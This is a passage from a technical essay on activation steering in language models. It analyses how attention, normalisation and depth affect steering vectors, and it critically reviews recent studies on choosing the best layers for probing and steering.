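| One token | That token | 0.000008 | 1.4 |
| One token | Each other token | 0.000008 | 0.44 |

A vector added to every token grows 58-fold, but so does the existing common part, so their relative size stays the same and the growth is not an advantage in itself. Relative to the common part, a vector added to one token shrinks to about a fortieth of its original size, even at that token.

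Real heads can attend sharply, and one that attends almost entirely to token $k$ passes on the vector with little dilution. If a researcher steers only the generated tokens, a head passes on $W^\top v$ in proportion to its attention to those tokens.

### How steering changes attention

Attention weights don't stay fixed in practice, because the model computes queries and keys from the steered vectors. With $B = W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$ as before, adding $v$ to every token changes the scores to

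$$XBX^\top + XBv\,\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}\,v^\top BX^\top + (v^\top Bv)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

The terms $XBv\,\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $(v^\top Bv)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ add the same number to every entry of a row, so the softmax cancels them. What remains is $\mathbf{1}\,v^\top BX^\top$, which comes from the steered queries and raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by $v^\top Bx_j$. The common part contributes equally to all these scores, so only the between-token part $r_j$ of each token matters. For a small $v$, the change in attention alters the head's output at token $i$ by approximately

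$$v^\top B\,\Sigma_i\,W, \qquad \Sigma_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(r_j-\bar r_i)(r_j-\bar r_i)^\top ,$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average of the $r_j$ under token $i$'s attention weights. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how much the attended tokens vary, and halving the differences between tokens cuts it to a quarter.

Collapse theory predicts that as tokens become alike, a steering vector loses the effect it has by redirecting attention but keeps its direct effect $W^\top v$. For example, making a head attend to city names can't change its output if its tokens are all identical.

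In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, the two terms vary with the distance between tokens and no longer cancel exactly. But if the tokens are identical, changing the attention still has no effect on the head's output.

### The size of the vector relative to the stream

The residual connection carries $v$ forward even if no later block uses it. However, the stream usually grows with depth. In Everett's untrained network, it grew fivefold over 48 blocks, so a vector that started at 20% of the stream's length would end at 4% unless some block amplified it. This relative size matters in a Pre-Norm model because each block receives a normalised copy of the stream.

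Massive activations limit the effect further. If the first token has norm 1,000, adding a vector of norm 10 changes its normalised copy by at most about 1%. A head that gives this token 90% of its attention passes on only about a tenth of what the fixed-weight formula predicts, because the formula leaves out normalisation.

Sinii and colleagues found that normalisation can weaken a steering vector's effect. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, to improve answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at layers 23 and 24 raised average accuracy from 14% to only 21%, while those at layers 22 and 25 raised it to 36% and 38%. A vector trained just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The weak layers therefore performed poorly because of a normalisation step, not because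 of averaging over tokens.

### How long interventions last in trained models

The same experiments test the fixed-weight calculation. If attention weights stayed fixed and all blocks were linear, a vector added to every token would shift every token in the same direction at each later layer. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift. In the Qwen model, the similarity was always at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added. For a vector added at layer 0, it fell to 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The calculation is therefore a fair approximation over one or two layers but a poor one over twenty.

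The researchers also found that early steering did not turn into the vector that training finds at a later layer. By layer 20, the shift caused by steering at layer 0 had a cosine of only 0.03 with the vector trained for layer 20. Variation between tokens can't explain such a low value, because these shifts had a cosine of 0.35 with their own average.

Yet the interventions had similar effects on the output. At the end of the Qwen model, the average shifts from any two injection layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, except when one was the last layer. The team also trained vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the originals. These worked less well, though orthogonal vectors could in principle produce the same behaviour. Vectors at different layers thus seem to produce similar results in different ways.

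The team separated these routes in the last block. Adding the second-to-last layer's vector only after attention preserved more than half of its benefit in Qwen and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding it only to the queries or keys of any one head in Qwen had little effect. In both models, a vector trained directly after attention did as well as one trained before it. Steering there therefore did not require redirecting attention, but a result from one block near the output is weak evidence about steering at earlier layers, where many heads can still respond.

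The effect of a steering vector can also fade within a few layers. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, trained probes to predict how happy, sad or frightening Llama 3.1 8B would rate a story, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. Steering at one layer changed the probes' readings for only a few layers and did not change the model's ratings. Steering a range of seven or eight layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The researchers attribute the fading to later layers correcting the intervention.

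Averaging can't be the main reason that steering a single layer with probe weights failed, because difference-in-means vectors pass through the same attention blocks and worked at a single layer of the same model. Probe weights can rely on directions in which the model's vectors hardly vary, and later layers may not use those directions. Steering eight layers also adds eight vectors, so the comparison with one layer doesn't hold the total strength constant. A probe at a later layer can also miss a shift that has rotated, as the shifts in the maths experiments did. The unchanged ratings aren't enough to determine how the single-layer intervention failed.

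### Reading a concept through the output matrix

A steering vector that reaches the end of the network raises a word's score if it points towards that word's vector in the output matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether this alignment identifies good layers to steer. It measures the logit lens's accuracy at each layer, which is how often the output matrix, applied to that layer's activations, already ranks the correct word first.

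The main tests use five families of prompts with single-token answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word transformations and analogies. For each family, Billa chose one answer as the target and computed the difference between the mean vectors of prompts with and without that answer. Billa then added this difference to the vectors of the other prompts and measured steering success by how much the target's probability rose.

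In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Within each family, the rank correlation of lens accuracy with steering success across layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87.

Both quantities rise with depth, which accounts for part of the correlation. After a linear correction for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the geography correlation was no longer significant. The correction is incomplete because both curves stay near zero for most of the network and then climb steeply, and a straight line can't remove that shape. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, whatever the concept, would have achieved 79% to 100% of the best effect in all five families.

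Billa also compared concepts, using 24 pairs such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. A concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many of these concepts scored near zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but 0.84 or higher in the other three models.

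On Gemma, the score that the steering vector gives the target word predicted steering success slightly worse than lens accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.86. If direct alignment with the output were the whole explanation, that score should have been the best predictor. The score does explain why steering did almost nothing for odd and even numbers. Lens accuracy there was moderate, but more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd" along the steering vector.

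Billa's task favours late layers, because changing a single next word needs only a push in the right direction just before the output. When Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris, steering worked at layer 22 of Gemma but had no effect at the middle layer. Refusing a harmful request shapes the whole answer, and for that task steering worked from the middle layer onwards in a 16-layer Llama model. Its effect closely followed how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, which is much the same thing as a linear probe measures.

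### Why accurate probes can choose bad steering layers

A concept can be readable many layers before steering works. Billa trained a small neural network at each layer to correct the residual stream before applying the output matrix. This nonlinear probe recovered the answer 18 layers earlier than the logit lens for sequences, 15 for geography and 10 for arithmetic. For the other two families, word transformations and analogies, both methods recovered it at about the same depth.

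Billa concludes that the early layers hold these concepts in a nonlinear form. But a probe with 2.4 million parameters can also learn to work out the answer from the question. On geography, the probe reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60% of the prompts correctly. The probe must therefore have given some correct answers that Gemma did not, so its success on early layers does not show that Gemma had computed the answers.

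Linear probes scored above 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. Steering at the layers where the probes scored best achieved 87% of the best possible effect for arithmetic, but only about 1% for sequences. The high probe scores may mean little because few prompts had the target answer. If the probes separated those prompts from the rest, always guessing "no" would already score between 88% and 99%.

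*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares probing and steering on emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. The best layers for probing were between 29% and 100% of the way through the network, and the best layers for steering were between 48% and 74%. Steering worked best at an earlier layer than probing in two of the models, and at a later layer in MiniCPM-o.

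The team calls the narrower band an architectural invariant, which is a strong claim to base on three models, because three depths chosen at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six.

Their headline comparison, a 26-fold difference in effect in Qwen2.5-Omni, also changes both which layers are steered and how many. Steering towards joy at the best probing layer, the last of 28, raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The difference between single layers is therefore closer to sevenfold, and 30 prompts are too few to establish even that. The last layer's poor result is still unsurprising, because no later layer can turn a shift there into a different plan for the text. Sinii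 and colleagues found that their last-layer vector in Qwen mainly made answers begin with "To", and that adding this word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit.

The best layer to probe can differ even between models with the same architecture, so depth and attention type alone don't determine it. *Steering Without Breaking* compares MDLM and SEDD, two 12-layer diffusion language models trained on the same data with different losses. Sentiment probes were most accurate at layer 8 in MDLM and at the last layer, 11, in SEDD.

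In MDLM, steering worked best at earlier layers than probing did. The table compares groups of three layers. The swing is the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest steering in one direction and the strongest in the other.

| Steered layers in MDLM | Swing in positive texts | Probe accuracy at these layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74 points | 82.7–84.0% |
| 7–9 | 70 points | 84.0–84.7% |
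| 8–10 | 62 points | 84.0–84.7% |
| 9–11 | 60 points | 84.0–84.4% |

The dissociation is less stark than *Steering Without Breaking* presents it, because probe accuracy varies by only two points across the table, so these layers hardly differ in how readable sentiment is. They do differ in how many later layers can act on the intervention. The steering features also came from a separate autoencoder at each layer, and differences in their quality could contribute to the trend.

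### Chosen layers in fourteen models

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered seven pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, towards explaining things by analogy. The steering vector was the average difference between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that ask for a literal explanation, and Xu added it at every token position. A larger language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on analogy, fluency and relevance. The best layer was the one with the highest harmonic mean of the three scores.

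| Model | Layers | Best layer, base | Score, base | Best layer, tuned | Score, tuned | Direction settles, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 | 1.38 | 9 | 3.52 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5 | 1.36 | 18 | 3.90 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0 | 1.88 | 16 | 3.87 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 2.35 | 11 | 3.12 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 18 | 2.57 | 18 | 3.23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 29 | 3.05 | 24 | 3.14 | 32 |
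| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 45 | 2.67 | 25 | 3.20 | 46 |

In the tuned models, steering worked best at layers between 34% and 64% of the way through. The last column gives the layer where the analogy direction stops changing much from one layer to the next. Xu describes the best layers as close to this transition, but in the tuned models they come 6 to 21 layers before it. Steering therefore worked best before the model's representation of the concept had settled.

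The base Gemma models had flat, low scores at every layer, so their "best" layers are close to arbitrary. Xu infers that the analogy direction exists in these models but can't affect their output until instruction tuning connects it. The low scores alone don't prove this, because base Gemma models don't follow instructions and would score badly for relevance either way. Steering also changed the base 9B model's word probabilities much less than the tuned version's, which supports the inference. But Xu interprets an even smaller change in the tuned 32B Qwen model as a sign that the direction was already connected, so a small change alone doesn't show whether the direction is connected.

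Instruction tuning also changed the direction of the analogy vectors in Gemma. The cosine similarity between the base and tuned models' vectors was only 0.37 to 0.66, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen, whose base models had already seen instruction data. Tuning may therefore have changed how Gemma represents the concept as well as how later layers use it.

### What collapse theory adds to a simpler rule

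A simpler rule is that steering works at layers where the model has computed the concept and later layers still use it. For a small strength $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v_l$ to every token at layer $l$ changes an output score $s$ by approximately

$$\alpha\, v_l^\top \sum_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(l)}} .$$

The vector $v_l$ captures the concept only if the model has computed that concept by layer $l$. The derivatives measure how strongly the rest of the network responds. One backward pass gives the derivatives at all layers, so researchers could estimate which layers are good for small interventions without steering at each one.

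The maths experiments come close to isolating how the network responds to a steering vector, because training can find a useful vector at a layer even if the model has computed nothing relevant there. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at layer 0 achieved 73% of the improvement from steering all layers at once, compared with 90% at layer 16 and 53% at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 66% at layer 0, 92% at layer 9 and 21% at the last layer. Later layers can therefore make good use of a very early intervention. When difference-in-means vectors fail at early layers, a likely reason is that the difference doesn't yet represent the concept.

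The rule also explains why the best depth varies with the task. A style of explanation depends on computation across many later layers, so steering it near the output leaves too few layers to produce it, while a single word can be steered just before the output.

The averaging model gives no reason to expect steering to work best in the middle layers. If every layer has a residual connection and the same matrix $W = \omega I$, then a vector added to every token grows or shrinks by a factor of $1+\omega$ at each layer. A vector of fixed length therefore works best when added at the first layer if $\omega$ is positive, or at the last if $\omega$ is between −1 and 0. If the vector is scaled to the size of the common part at the layer where it is added, all layers work equally well.

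Measured rank doesn't identify the best steering layer either. Xu found that layer 18 was best for steering in both versions of Qwen2.5 7B, far from the layer of lowest rank (layer 4) but close to the best layer for probing truth (layer 19). The best layers in the tuned models all fall within the compression phase, but that phase is too broad for the overlap to mean much.

Collapse theory is more useful for predicting which tokens to steer and how the intervention spreads. It predicts that the effect of steering one token should fade fastest where attention is diffuse, while the effect of steering every token should not. It also predicts that a steering vector will redirect attention less where tokens are more alike. Researchers could test this by steering each layer twice, once with attention weights frozen at their unsteered values and once with them free to change. If tokens with massive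 activations are excluded, the gap between the two results should shrink as tokens become more alike.
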